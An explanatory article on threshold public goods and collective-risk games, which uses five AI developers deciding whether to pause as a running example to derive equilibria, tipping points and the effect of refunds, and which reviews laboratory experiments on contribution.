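# Threshold public goods and collective-risk games: when enough players must hold back together

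## What is a game in which enough players must hold back?

In a threshold public goods game, a group gains a shared benefit, or escapes a shared loss, only if enough of its members give something up. Suppose five companies develop AI systems, and all five become safer if at least three of them pause. A company that pauses loses some revenue and some of its lead. Put the benefit at 1 for each company and the loss from pausing at 0.2. If three pause, they end up with 0.8 each, which is better than the 0 everyone gets when nobody pauses. The other two get 1 each, because they share the benefit without pausing. Every company therefore wants three to pause but would rather not be one of them. The figures are illustrative, and real AI developers' payoffs may not follow this pattern.

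Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes such a case by the number of players, n, and the number that must act, k. Here n is 5 and k is 3. The threshold is the number of contributors, or in some games the total contribution, at which the benefit appears. To hold back is to accept the private loss that comes with restraint, and to race is to continue at full speed. Most researchers call holding back "contributing" or "volunteering" and racing "defecting" or "free-riding", but the arithmetic is the same.

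A public good is a benefit that is hard to withhold from any member of a group, whether or not that member helped to provide it. Street lighting, clean air and national defence are the usual examples. Many definitions add that one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. To free-ride is to enjoy the good and leave others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases in which people pool resources from "constraint" cases, in which they contribute by limiting what they do, as countries do when they cut pollution. A pause is a contribution of the second kind.

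### Goods that grow bit by bit and goods that need a threshold

Suppose first that there is no threshold, and that each pause makes all five companies safer by 0.1. A company that pauses gives up 0.2 and gets back 0.1, so it loses 0.1, while the five companies together gain 0.5 in safety. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though each ends up with 0.3 if all five pause and 0 if none does. Game theorists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) gives the general rule that, for a good that grows in equal steps, a player's gain from contributing is their share of what the contribution produces, minus its cost. This gain doesn't depend on how many others contribute, so free-riding is always the better choice if the share is smaller than the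 cost.

The economist Vilfredo Pareto described this situation in 1916, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If everyone but one person refrains from some harmful act, he wrote, the community loses very little, while that person gains far more than they lose as a member of the community. But a threshold can make the community's loss large. If exactly three of the five companies are pausing and one resumes work, the group loses the entire benefit.

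Economists had long expected private giving to pay for too little of any public good. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, explain why a jump of this kind can change that result. If a fund buys as much of the good as donations allow, a donor who gives a dollar less removes only a dollar's worth of the good, and the donor's own share of that loss is less than a dollar. The donor is therefore better off keeping the dollar. This changes only where a small cut in one person's gift causes a large fall in what the group receives.

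Some thresholds come from engineering. Half a bridge is of little use, as Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009) point out in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, whereas a community library can open with whatever books people donate. Many cases lie between these two. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, treats "lumpiness" as a matter of degree. His example is lakes and fisheries, which can withstand a good deal of exploitation but lose most of their value past some critical level.

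### The three positions of a player

Under the rule that three of the five companies must pause, one company has to decide whether to pause without knowing what the other four will do.

If none or only one of the others holds back, the company's own pause would bring the count to two at most, which is too few. The company would lose 0.2 and gain nothing, so it does better to race.

If exactly two (k − 1) of the others hold back, the company's choice decides the outcome for everybody. It gets 0.8 if it pauses and 0 if it races. Game theorists call a player in this position pivotal. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) bases its whole account of such games on the probability of being pivotal.

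If enough of the others, three or four, already hold back, the benefit will arrive whatever the company does. The company then gets 1 if it races and 0.8 if it pauses.

The table shows these payoffs for three values of k. For comparison, the top row shows the good that grows by 0.1 per pause. Each cell gives the payoff from holding back, then the payoff from racing, with the better one in bold.

| Rule (n = 5, cost 0.2) | 0 others hold back | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
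|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold, 0.1 per pause | −0.1 / **0** | 0 / **0.1** | 0.1 / **0.2** | 0.2 / **0.3** | 0.3 / **0.4** |
| k = 1, benefit 1 | **0.8** / 0 | 0.8 / **1** | 0.8 / **1** | 0.8 / **1** | 0.8 / **1** |
| k = 3, benefit 1 | −0.2 / **0** | −0.2 / **0** | **0.8** / 0 | 0.8 / **1** | 0.8 / **1** |
| k = 5, benefit 1 | −0.2 / **0** | −0.2 / **0** | −0.2 / **0** | −0.2 / **0** | **0.8** / 0 |

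In the top row, holding back is never the better choice. Each row with a threshold has one cell where it is, and that cell moves to the right as k rises. A company that holds back gains 0.8 if exactly the right number of others do too, and loses 0.2 otherwise, so its decision depends on its guess about how many others will. Rauchdobler and colleagues describe a threshold as turning a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, and add that the better incentives help only players who manage to coordinate.

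The benefit must also exceed what the pivotal player has to pay. Hovi gives the example of fishermen who want a lighthouse and agree to split its cost equally among those who join, so each pays less as more join. Anyone who joins is committed to building the lighthouse, even alone. A fisherman is therefore pivotal only when nobody else has joined, and then he must pay the whole cost. If the lighthouse costs more than it is worth to him alone, he stays out whatever the others do, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

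A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Hovi describes it as an outcome in which nobody has reason to regret their choice, given what the others chose. With k = 3, there are two kinds of equilibrium in which each company either pauses or races with certainty. In one, nobody pauses, because a lone pause would achieve nothing. In the other, exactly three pause, and five companies can form ten different trios. Four pausing companies are not in equilibrium, since any one of them could go back to work and gain 0.2 while the other three still met the threshold. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, from which most later work on these games descends, found that having just enough contributors is always an equilibrium. The rules do not determine which players contribute. Companies that cannot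 settle this may each pause with some probability p, which adds equilibria of another kind.

### From one volunteer to everybody

When k = 1, one pause is enough for all five. Diekmann (1985) named this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists have observed among bystanders. In the standard example, a group of people on a dock see somebody drowning. One rescuer is enough, but everyone would prefer that someone else do it. With two players it becomes the game of chicken, which *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2024) describes as two drivers approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each wants the other to swerve, and they crash if neither does. No choice is best regardless of what the others do. A player who expects nobody else to pause should pause, since one player can secure the benefit alone, so universal racing is not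 an equilibrium here. The group can still fail if everyone waits for someone else to act.

Diekmann calls this free-riding, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts chicken as a collective action problem and not as a free-rider problem in the strict sense. The disagreement is about labels, since both accept that each player wants somebody else to make the sacrifice.

When k = n, all five must pause. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if every one of them stays at his post, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Hovi borrows a suburban version in which one lawn mower ruins a quiet Sunday morning for the whole street, so no resident can mow and still enjoy the silence. Nobody can free-ride in this game. If all the others hold back, each player wants to do the same, and everyone is best off when all hold back. But universal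 racing is also an equilibrium, and a small doubt can lead to it. A resident who wrongly suspects a single neighbour of caring more for his lawn than for the quiet no longer has a reason not to mow. In the 1730s, David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but he thought that a thousand people could not do it.

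Between these extremes, both difficulties are present. Hovi's example is a committee vote in which one faction has more members than it needs for a majority, and every member would rather skip the trip. A member may stay home because he expects his side to lose anyway or because he expects it to win without him. The five companies are in the same position when k = 3. A company may race because it expects too few others to pause or because it expects enough to pause without it, and an observer cannot tell which. The two motives also need different remedies, because assurance that others will pause helps a pessimistic company but gives one that already counts on three others another reason to keep racing.

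With an intermediate threshold, one company cannot secure the benefit alone, as it could with k = 1. Hovi conjectures, without proving it, that success is therefore less likely, other things being equal. But a single company that refuses to pause cannot prevent the benefit either, as it could with k = 5, so long as three of the remaining four hold back.

### Three families of games

In k-of-n volunteering, each player chooses once whether to pay a fixed cost, and the benefit appears if at least k of the n players pay. The five companies play this kind of game. Palfrey and Rosenthal studied it both with and without a refund for contributors when too few players contribute.

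In provision-point funding, players choose how much to give. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example, neighbours give any sum they like towards a streetlight. A collector buys it if the total covers the price, and otherwise returns the money. The provision point is the total needed for the purchase to go ahead.

In the collective-risk dilemma, players contribute to avoid losing money they already have. Each player starts with a sum of money and decides over several rounds, often ten, how much to put towards a group target. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what is left of their own money. If it falls short, they lose that remainder with a known probability r. Researchers devised the game with dangerous climate change in mind. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* explains that they did so because the usual public goods game, in which the benefit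 grows steadily, does not fit that case.

When players can choose how much to contribute, they may disagree over how to share the burden. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), pairs of players sorted recycling and needed 84 items between them, more than either could sort alone. In equilibrium, the players again either contribute nothing or meet the threshold exactly, but many different splits meet it exactly. In one version of the game that Rauchdobler and colleagues ran, three players had 20 points each and needed to contribute 39 in total. If they met the threshold exactly, each received 19.5 points from the common pot and kept whatever they had not contributed. The obvious split is 13 each, but 19, 19 and 1 is also an equilibrium, because a player who gives 19 finishes with 20.5 points and would have only 20 if they gave nothing and the group missed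 the threshold.

Whether players gain something or avoid losing it makes little difference to the theory. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, describe the k-of-n game as a loss that everyone suffers when too few players volunteer, and note that the two descriptions lead to the same behaviour in their model. If each of the five companies starts with 1 and loses 1 when fewer than three pause, every figure in the k = 3 row of the table stays the same.

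The collective-risk dilemma differs from that row because players stand to lose the money they have kept. Suppose a player starts with 1 and gives 0.2, the group falls short, and r is 0.9. The player can expect to keep 0.08, compared with 0.1 for someone who gave nothing. The wasted gift costs 0.02 on average, whereas a wasted pause costs the full 0.2. If r is below 0.2, however, even a pivotal player does better to keep the money and take the risk.

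The number of rounds also matters. A company that must choose once, at the same time as its rivals, has to guess which of the three positions it is in. Players who contribute over several rounds and can see the running total learn this as they go. They can make up for a slow start, or wait to see whether the others will.

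## What does theory predict when k of n players must act?

Palfrey and Rosenthal's game without refunds extends the five companies' problem to any n and k. The benefit is again worth 1 to each player, and holding back costs each player c, which is less than 1. All players know n, k and c, and they choose at the same time.

If no player randomizes and k is above 1, then in equilibrium either nobody contributes or exactly k players do, as with the five companies. Both kinds of equilibrium are strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone ends up worse off. Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, distinguish two resulting problems. A group may be stuck with nobody contributing, even though every member would prefer to have the benefit, and a group that wants the benefit must still settle who contributes.

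### The chance of being pivotal

If the players are alike and cannot talk, nothing singles out which of them should hold back. Theorists then look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every player holds back with the same probability p. Each company may have small private reasons for or against a pause, and p is then the chance of a pause as its rivals see it, so the model does not require any company to choose at random.

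A company will let its choice vary in this way only if pausing and racing are worth the same to it. A pause costs c for certain, and it gains the company 1 only if exactly k − 1 of the others are pausing too. The two options are therefore equal when the chance of being pivotal equals the cost:

C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = c

The first term counts the ways of picking k − 1 players from the other n − 1. The rest is the probability that those players hold back and the other n − k rivals race. With five companies, a threshold of three and a cost of 0.2, the condition becomes 6p²(1 − p)² = 0.2, where 6 is the number of different pairs that four rivals can form.

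The left-hand side is zero when p is 0, because no rival pauses, and when p is 1, because all four do. In between, it rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak is at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1), where on average k − 1 of the other players hold back. For the five companies, the peak is at p = 0.5, where a company's chance of being pivotal is 0.375.

If pausing costs more than 0.375, the height of the peak, no value of p makes it worthwhile, and the only symmetric equilibrium is the one in which nobody pauses. If it costs less, the condition has two solutions, one on each side of the peak. At exactly 0.375 they merge into one. Chen and colleagues give the critical cost as (k − 1)/(n − 1), which would be 0.5 here, but that is the value of p at the peak, not its height.

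At a cost of 0.2, the solutions are p ≈ 0.76 and p ≈ 0.24. With the higher one, at least three companies pause about 91% of the time, and each company's expected payoff is about 0.75. With the lower one, these figures fall to about 9% and 0.05. Pausing and racing have the same expected payoff at each solution, so a company's payoff equals what it would get by racing, which is the probability that at least three of the other four pause. Nöldeke and Peña show that the higher solution is always better for everyone, and they base their analysis on it.

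After a small disturbance, p returns to 0.76 but moves further away from 0.24. Suppose companies come to expect each rival to pause with probability 0.8 instead of 0.76. The chance of being pivotal drops to 0.15, less than the cost, so racing becomes the better choice and p falls back. If they expect 0.7, the chance rises to 0.26, pausing becomes the better choice, and p climbs again. If p instead starts at 0.24 and rises to 0.3, a company is pivotal often enough to want to pause, so p keeps rising towards 0.76, whereas if p drops to 0.2, racing is the better choice and p falls to zero.

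So 0.76 is stable and 0.24 is a tipping point. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a model from evolutionary biology, in which the behaviour that currently earns more spreads through a large population. They call the region below the tipping point a "defection trap", because a population that starts with no volunteers stays that way even though a much better stable state exists. They also tried sharing an outside reward among the volunteers. Once the reward is larger than one player's cost, a lone volunteer gains by volunteering, so a population with no volunteers no longer stays that way. But a small reward may support too few volunteers to meet the threshold reliably.

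Even the good equilibrium is wasteful. Exactly three companies pause only a quarter of the time. Four or five pause 65% of the time, and in the remaining 9% too few pause, so those that do gain nothing by it. If three named companies were certain to pause, the five would average 0.88 each, compared with 0.75 here. About three quarters of that difference comes from the failures and the rest from unnecessary pauses. The companies would do slightly better than in this equilibrium even if all five paused, getting 0.8 each, although two of the pauses would be unnecessary. They cannot sustain this without a binding arrangement, because each would want to resume work.

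### Raising the cost or the threshold

With k still at 3, a cost of 0.1 gives a stable p of 0.85 and a success rate of 97%. At a cost of 0.3, p is 0.66 and the success rate is 78%. The success rate falls to 50% as the cost approaches 0.375, and drops to zero once the cost exceeds that. A small rise in the cost of restraint can thus end restraint, even though the benefit is unchanged. At a cost of 0.4, three pauses would still cost the group 1.2 in total and bring it 5, and three companies chosen in advance would still be willing to pause.

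The table shows the best symmetric equilibrium for each threshold k, keeping five players and a cost of 0.2. The last column gives the tipping point, the value of p below which restraint breaks down.

| k | Highest chance of being pivotal | Stable p | Success | Payoff per player | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 87% | 0.80 | none |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 87% | 0.76 | 0.06 |
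| 3 | 0.375 | 0.76 | 91% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Success becomes more likely as more players are needed. When only two of the five companies have to pause, each can hope that two others will do it. When four have to, the group can spare only one, and each company is much more willing to pause. This goes against Hovi's conjecture that a group needing several contributors will succeed less often than one needing a single volunteer.

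But the tipping point also rises. With k = 2, companies that give each rival only a 10% chance of pausing will still reach the good equilibrium. With k = 4, the same companies would give up on pausing, and so would companies that put the chance at 40%. Hovi's pessimism is justified for groups like these. A high threshold helps players who already trust one another, but it makes it harder for suspicious players to start cooperating.

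Real players rarely have identical costs, or know each other's. In *The Difficulty of Easy Projects*, Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2021) studied a game in which each player's cost is private. They found that for standard distributions of costs, valuable projects are more likely to succeed if they require more contributors. Easier projects do better only when extremely high costs are unusually common. They conclude that a government grant towards a project can make it less likely to succeed, because reducing the number of contributors still needed gives each player more reason to leave the job to others.

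### Adding players

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups do less for their common interests. Nöldeke and Peña proved a version of this for a fixed threshold above 1. In the best symmetric equilibrium, each additional player lowers the probability that any one player contributes, the probability that the group succeeds, and everyone's expected payoff.

Larger groups succeed less often, even though each additional player is another possible contributor. If p stayed the same, adding a player would make success more likely. But it would also make it less likely that exactly k − 1 others contribute, so contributing would no longer be worthwhile. So p has to fall until the chance of being pivotal is back up to c, and Nöldeke and Peña show that this fall always outweighs the help from the extra player. With k = 3 and c = 0.2, the chance of success drops from 91% with five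 players to 77% with ten, then levels off at about 64% as the group grows further.

With k = 3, the chance of success levels off as the group grows because the cost ceiling never drops below 0.27. Higher thresholds have lower ceilings in large groups, so failure may be the only outcome left. In Nöldeke and Peña's example, with k = 6 and the same cost of 0.2, a group of seven succeeds about 97% of the time and a group of 22 about 47%. With a 23rd player, the ceiling falls just below 0.2, and the only symmetric equilibrium left is the one in which nobody contributes.

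These figures keep k fixed while the group grows. If the threshold is instead a fixed share of the group, restraint always collapses once the group is large enough, as Palfrey and Rosenthal argued in their original paper. For example, if three fifths of the players must hold back at a cost of 0.2 each, a group of 15 has a symmetric equilibrium with some restraint, but a group of 20 does not.

Nöldeke and Peña find that, in large groups, the expected number of contributors keeps rising with n even as the success rate falls, provided the cost of contributing is low enough (below roughly 0.1 when k = 3).

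The volunteer's dilemma, where k = 1, is milder. With a cost of 0.2, the chance of success declines from 96% with two players towards 80% in very large groups, but each player's expected payoff stays at 0.8 because anyone can secure the benefit by volunteering. When costs are private, *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) shows that nobody is worse off in a larger group and that players with high costs are better off, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost. In experiments, individuals do volunteer less often as the group grows, but the group's success typically does not fall, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025).

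### Players who can tell each other apart

All these predictions assume interchangeable players, but five companies have names and histories, and they could agree on which three will pause. Such an agreement needs no enforcement once everyone believes it will hold, because each of the three is pivotal and loses 0.8 by breaking it. Nöldeke and Peña acknowledge that their assumption fails when the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to what each did before.

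Laboratory evidence supports the objection. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) studied small groups that obtained a benefit only if a set number of members contributed a fixed sum. Groups that could talk beforehand specified exactly who would contribute, and they always obtained the benefit. Without discussion, 35% of groups fell short, and slightly more than half of those that succeeded had more contributors than they needed. The groups that could not talk therefore made both mistakes that the symmetric equilibrium predicts. The researchers credit the other groups' success to each chosen contributor knowing that their own payment was critical and that the other chosen contributors were in the same situation.

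The symmetric equilibrium is best read as a prediction for a group with no organisation. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, defend it on the ground that singling out k players already takes some communication. A group that can communicate has several ways to choose them. If everyone's cost is known to be 0.2, the companies could draw three names by lot. Each company would expect a payoff of 0.88 before the draw, and those drawn would find it worthwhile to comply.

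A lottery is less reliable when only the players themselves know how much they would give up by acting. Battaglini and Palfrey imagine a community event that needs three helpers out of ten residents and is worth 0.5 to each resident. A resident who values a free afternoon at more than 0.5 will not help, even if the event depends on it. The organisers can do better by first asking who is willing. If too few people come forward, nobody has to do anything. If enough do, the organisers choose exactly three at random, and those three comply because each knows that the event would fail without them. This does not guarantee success, because some residents will still keep quiet and hope that enough others come forward. In large groups, though, it comes close to the best that any arrangement can achieve without payments or force.

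Companies that know each other still have to settle which three will pause, and each would rather be outside the trio, where it gets 1, than inside, where it gets 0.8. Dufwenberg and Patel modified Palfrey and Rosenthal's game so that players also want to return kindness. They found that, without refunds, this changes none of the equilibria in which players choose with certainty. An outsider may be grateful to the three that paused, but it cannot return the favour, because its own pause would do nothing for them.

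Goodwill matters only if extra contributors reduce the cost to the others. In one of Dufwenberg and Patel's examples, two of three players must contribute, extra contributions lower everyone's share of the cost, and two of the players care strongly about reciprocating each other's kindness. In the only strict equilibrium, those two contribute.

Suppose one of the five companies publicly and irrevocably commits to a pause before the others choose. At least two of the remaining four must now pause as well. In their stable equilibrium, each pauses with probability 0.69 instead of 0.76, because each relies a little on the company that has already committed, and the group's success rate stays at about 91%. But the tipping point falls from 0.24 to 0.08, so restraint can take hold with much less trust among the four. If a second company commits, the other three face a volunteer's dilemma, and all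 three racing is no longer an equilibrium.

An early commitment is therefore valuable if the group might otherwise collapse into racing. In a group that would have done well anyway, it helps the rivals but hurts the company that makes it. The first company to commit averages about 0.71 and its rivals 0.77, compared with 0.75 for all five if nobody had moved first, so every company would prefer that a rival commit first.

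### Waiting for others to join

Many real decisions allow this kind of waiting. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) cites an average of 810 days for countries to ratify the 1992 United Nations climate convention. In the paper's model, each player has a private cost and can join in any of an unlimited number of rounds. Joining is public and irreversible, and players bear their cost when they join. The benefit arrives once k players have joined, and everyone prefers it sooner. Some players may have costs so high that they would never join, even if the outcome depended on them.

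Each round has a cut-off, and players whose costs are below it volunteer. When k = 1, the cut-off rises towards the full value of the benefit for as long as nobody volunteers. This is because each round without a volunteer shows players that the others' costs are above that round's cut-off, which gives them less reason to wait for someone else. If at least one player's cost is below the value of the benefit, somebody eventually volunteers, and the only loss is the delay.

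When k is above 1, a round in which nobody acts also makes the project look less likely to succeed. Suppose that three of five companies must pause and that after several rounds nobody has. Each company now knows that all the others have fairly high costs. A company that went first would pay at once and then depend on two of these reluctant rivals to follow. If it judges this too unlikely to justify the expense, it waits. Its rivals reason the same way, so another round passes without a pause. Since everybody expected this, they learn nothing new and have no reason to act differently in any later round.

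Battaglini and Palfrey prove that in every symmetric equilibrium of their model, the group has some chance of success and some chance of stopping for good before it reaches the threshold, even if enough members have costs below the benefit. This holds for any group of more than two players and any threshold between 1 and n. If the process stops early, players who have already joined bear their costs without receiving the benefit. Shortening the time between rounds does not remove this risk.

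Joining can still stall even if everyone's cost is known to be lower than the benefit, so that any pivotal player would join. The group could avoid this by having k designated players all join in the first round, whatever their private costs, but it would need a way to designate them. Without one, an equilibrium in which joining can stall exists for benefits up to at least twice the highest possible cost to a player.

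In very large groups, the outcome depends on how fast k, the number who must act, grows with the group size n. A player joins only if the cost is below the benefit multiplied by the chance of being pivotal, and among many players that chance is at best of the order of 1/√k. If costs are spread evenly, the share of players willing to join at once is of the same order. Immediate success requires this share to be at least k/n, which is possible only if k grows more slowly than n^(2/3). A thousandfold increase in group size, for instance, leaves room for only a hundredfold increase in k. In Battaglini and Palfrey's terms, k/n must shrink faster than the cube root of 1/n. If it does, there is an equilibrium in which a large group succeeds almost at once. If k/n shrinks more slowly, or stays constant, every player's expected gain falls to zero in every symmetric equilibrium. The result applies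 to groups that grow without limit and gives no cut-off for a group of five, where the danger is that joining stalls partway.

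## Does it help to refund contributions when the target is missed?

Fund-raisers can ease contributors' fear of paying for nothing by promising to return the money if the total falls short. Most research on these refunds concerns provision-point funding, in which people may give any amount.

### How provision-point funding works

Suppose five neighbours want a streetlight that costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of them, or 150 in all. Each makes a private offer, and a collector buys the light if the offers reach 100.

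The collector also needs a rule for whether to keep or return the money after a shortfall, and another for what to do with a surplus. If the neighbours offer 22 each, the surplus is 10, which the collector can keep, return in proportion to the offers (2 each), or spend on more lighting. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports that in a 1998 laboratory comparison by Marks and Croson, people gave most when the surplus bought more of the good.

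Everyone offering 20 is an equilibrium. Each neighbour gains 10, and anyone who cut their offer to 19 would save 1 but lose a light worth 30. So are offers of 28, 27, 25, 20 and 0. The first neighbour gains only 2 and the last gains 30, yet the first does better by paying than by letting the project fail. Any split is an equilibrium if the offers add up to exactly 100 and nobody offers more than 30. Each neighbour prefers the splits in which the others pay more.

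Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, with or without a refund. If the other four offer nothing, the fifth would have to pay 100 for a light worth 30.

### What a refund changes in theory

Palfrey and Rosenthal compared the two shortfall rules in their yes-or-no game. With a refund, a contributor pays the cost c only if the group succeeds. Contributing then gains a player 1 − c if exactly k − 1 others contribute, costs c if k or more others do, and makes no difference otherwise. In a symmetric equilibrium with some restraint, the gain and the loss balance:

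(1 − c) × P(exactly k − 1 others) = c × P(at least k others)

With a refund, the solution for the five companies, with a threshold of three and a cost of 0.2, is p ≈ 0.77, compared with a stable solution of 0.76 without one. The group succeeds about 91% of the time under either rule, so a refund adds very little for companies that already trust one another. Its main effect is to remove the tipping point, which was 0.24. A company now does better to join if it sees any chance that others will, because it gets its contribution back if the attempt fails.

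A refund also leads companies to pause at some costs that would otherwise deter them all. At a cost of 0.4, no company pauses in the symmetric equilibrium without a refund. With a refund, each company pauses with probability 0.62, and the group reaches its target 71% of the time.

The effect of a refund depends on the threshold k. When k = 1, a refund has no effect, because a single contribution always meets the target. When k = n, a refund solves the whole problem in theory. Nobody can free-ride when everyone must contribute, and the refund removes the risk of a wasted contribution, so contributing is never worse than not contributing.

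Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that every mixed equilibrium without a refund, symmetric or not, has a counterpart with a refund in which more players contribute on average. They also found that all the equilibria in which players choose with certainty survive when a refund is introduced, and that a refund can add others. With k = 3, for example, one company may pledge while four race. This misses the target but is still an equilibrium, because the company gets its pledge back and so has no reason to withdraw it, and no single rival could bring the count to three.

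The streetlight has similar equilibria. If all five neighbours offer 15, the total is 75. Any one of them would have to offer 40 to close the gap, so nobody does. Nobody gains by offering less either, because the offers are refunded.

Bagnoli and Lipman argued that outcomes like this are not believable. A neighbour who raises an offer from 15 to 29 loses nothing if the project fails anyway, and gains if the others turn out slightly more generous than expected. But the argument depends on which surprises people consider likely. In Bagnoli and Lipman's own example, three people each value a light at 0.5, and it costs 1. Suppose that anyone who departs from offering nothing most probably offers the full 0.5. The other two will then almost certainly offer 0, 0.5 or 1 between them. If they offer 0, the third person cannot fund the light with an offer of up to 0.5. If they offer 0.5, the third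 person would have to pay 0.5 for a light worth 0.5. If they offer 1, the light is funded without the third person's help. So offering nothing remains the best choice.

But a neighbour who offers their full valuation gains nothing even if the project succeeds. Bagnoli and Lipman therefore first exclude any offer if another one never does worse and sometimes does better, whatever the other neighbours do. They then keep only the equilibria that survive a small chance of mistakes among the remaining offers. They proved that in all these equilibria, the neighbours buy the light if their combined valuations exceed its price, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. The neighbours may still split the cost very unevenly.

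The theorem assumes that all players know the price and one another's valuations, that each can pay their full valuation, and that they reason carefully enough to discard poor offers and expect others to do the same. It also covers only a single light. For the case where the neighbours might buy several, Bagnoli and Lipman had to add more rounds of offers and a stricter test of which equilibria are believable.

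Even with refunds, the outcome is inefficient when players know neither the price nor each other's valuations. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, studied refunds when each player knows only their own valuation and the price is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. In equilibrium, each player offers half the difference between their valuation and what they expect the others to give in total, or nothing if that difference is negative. Suppose the five neighbours' valuations lie between 20 and 40 and average 30, and the price may be anything up to 200. Each offers 5 on average, and they buy the light one time in eight, although it is worth its price three times in four. The refund protects them from a wasted payment, but each still offers less in the hope that the others will cover most of the price.

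### Separating fear from free-riding

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested the two motives separately in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*. They put people in groups of seven, gave each person $5, and had them choose once whether to contribute all of it or keep it. If at least k people contributed, everyone received $10, so contributors ended with $10 and the others with $15. If fewer did, contributors ended with nothing and the others kept their $5.

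One variation, a money-back guarantee, returned the $5 to contributors if the group failed. This removed the fear of contributing in vain but left the temptation to free-ride. The other, a "fair share" rule, left non-contributors in a successful group with $10, the same as contributors. Free-riding then brought no advantage, but a contributor could still lose $5 if too few others contributed.

The table shows the percentage of players who contributed under each rule. The success rates are calculated from these percentages, assuming the seven players chose independently.

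| Rule | Contributed, k = 3 | Calculated success, k = 3 | Contributed, k = 5 | Calculated success, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 51% | 79% | 64% | 51% |
| Money-back guarantee | 61% | 91% | 65% | 53% |
| Fair share | 86% | over 99% | 93% | 99% |

Across three replications, Dawes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in contributions between the guarantee and the standard game, but the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly. Removing the temptation to free-ride therefore increased contributions far more than removing the fear of a wasted payment.

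Their explanation is that a guarantee can undermine itself, because a player who expects it to encourage the others will also expect the group to succeed without their own contribution, and so has more reason to keep the $5. Under the fair-share rule, a player who expects success gains nothing by not contributing. The players' predictions about one another gave this explanation some support, but Dawes and colleagues concluded that expectations alone could not explain the results.

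The guarantee also had less room to raise contributions than theory would suggest. Contributing cost each player half of what success was worth to them. With seven players and a threshold (k) of three or five, the symmetric equilibrium includes some contributions only if the cost is below about a third of that value, so theory predicted that nobody would contribute in the standard game. In fact, at least half did. With the guarantee, the predicted contribution rate is 34% for k = 3 and 66% for k = 5, and the observed rate for k = 5 was almost exactly as predicted. The guarantee had little effect with k = 5 mainly because people were already contributing at that rate without it.

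### What happens when groups play repeatedly

Later experiments, including a large set from Canada, found more evidence that refunds help. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) ran 45 sessions with business and economics students for *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*. In each session, ten students played the same game for 14 or 25 rounds, and each student started every round with 10 tokens. If the group met its threshold, every member received a reward.

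In some sessions, students had to give all 10 of their tokens or none, and the group needed 50, making this a k-of-n game in which five of ten had to contribute. Without a refund, groups offered rewards of 11 to 30 tokens met the threshold in 9 of 139 rounds. At 40 tokens they met it in 16 of 50, and at 85 tokens in 23 of 25. These results fit the symmetric equilibrium fairly well, since it allows contributions only when the reward is above about 38 tokens. With a refund and rewards of 11 to 30 tokens, groups met the threshold in 22 of 75 rounds.

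A reward of 20 tokens gives the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, whose players chose only once. The refund made no visible difference in the first five rounds, when the two groups without a refund gave 42 and 38 tokens on average and the group with a refund gave 36. By the last five of 25 rounds, one group without a refund had fallen to 6 tokens, while the group with a refund was giving 42. The other group without a refund stopped after 14 rounds, still giving 36. These are single sessions, but they suggest that a refund may matter less for people's first choice than for what they do after a disappointment, which is why a one-shot test might find little effect.

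In the remaining sessions, students could give any part of their tokens. The table compares the rewards that Cadsby and Maynes tried both with and without a refund.

| Threshold (tokens) | Reward per player | Rounds met without refund | Rounds met with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 3 of 39 (8%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 25 | 20 | 25 of 39 (64%) | 22 of 39 (56%) |
| 50 | 7.5 | 0 of 50 (0%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
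| 50 | 11 | 9 of 75 (12%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| 50 | 20 | 13 of 64 (20%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| 50 | 30 | 12 of 50 (24%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| 75 | 10 | 2 of 25 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| 75 | 22.5 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| 75 | 32.5 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

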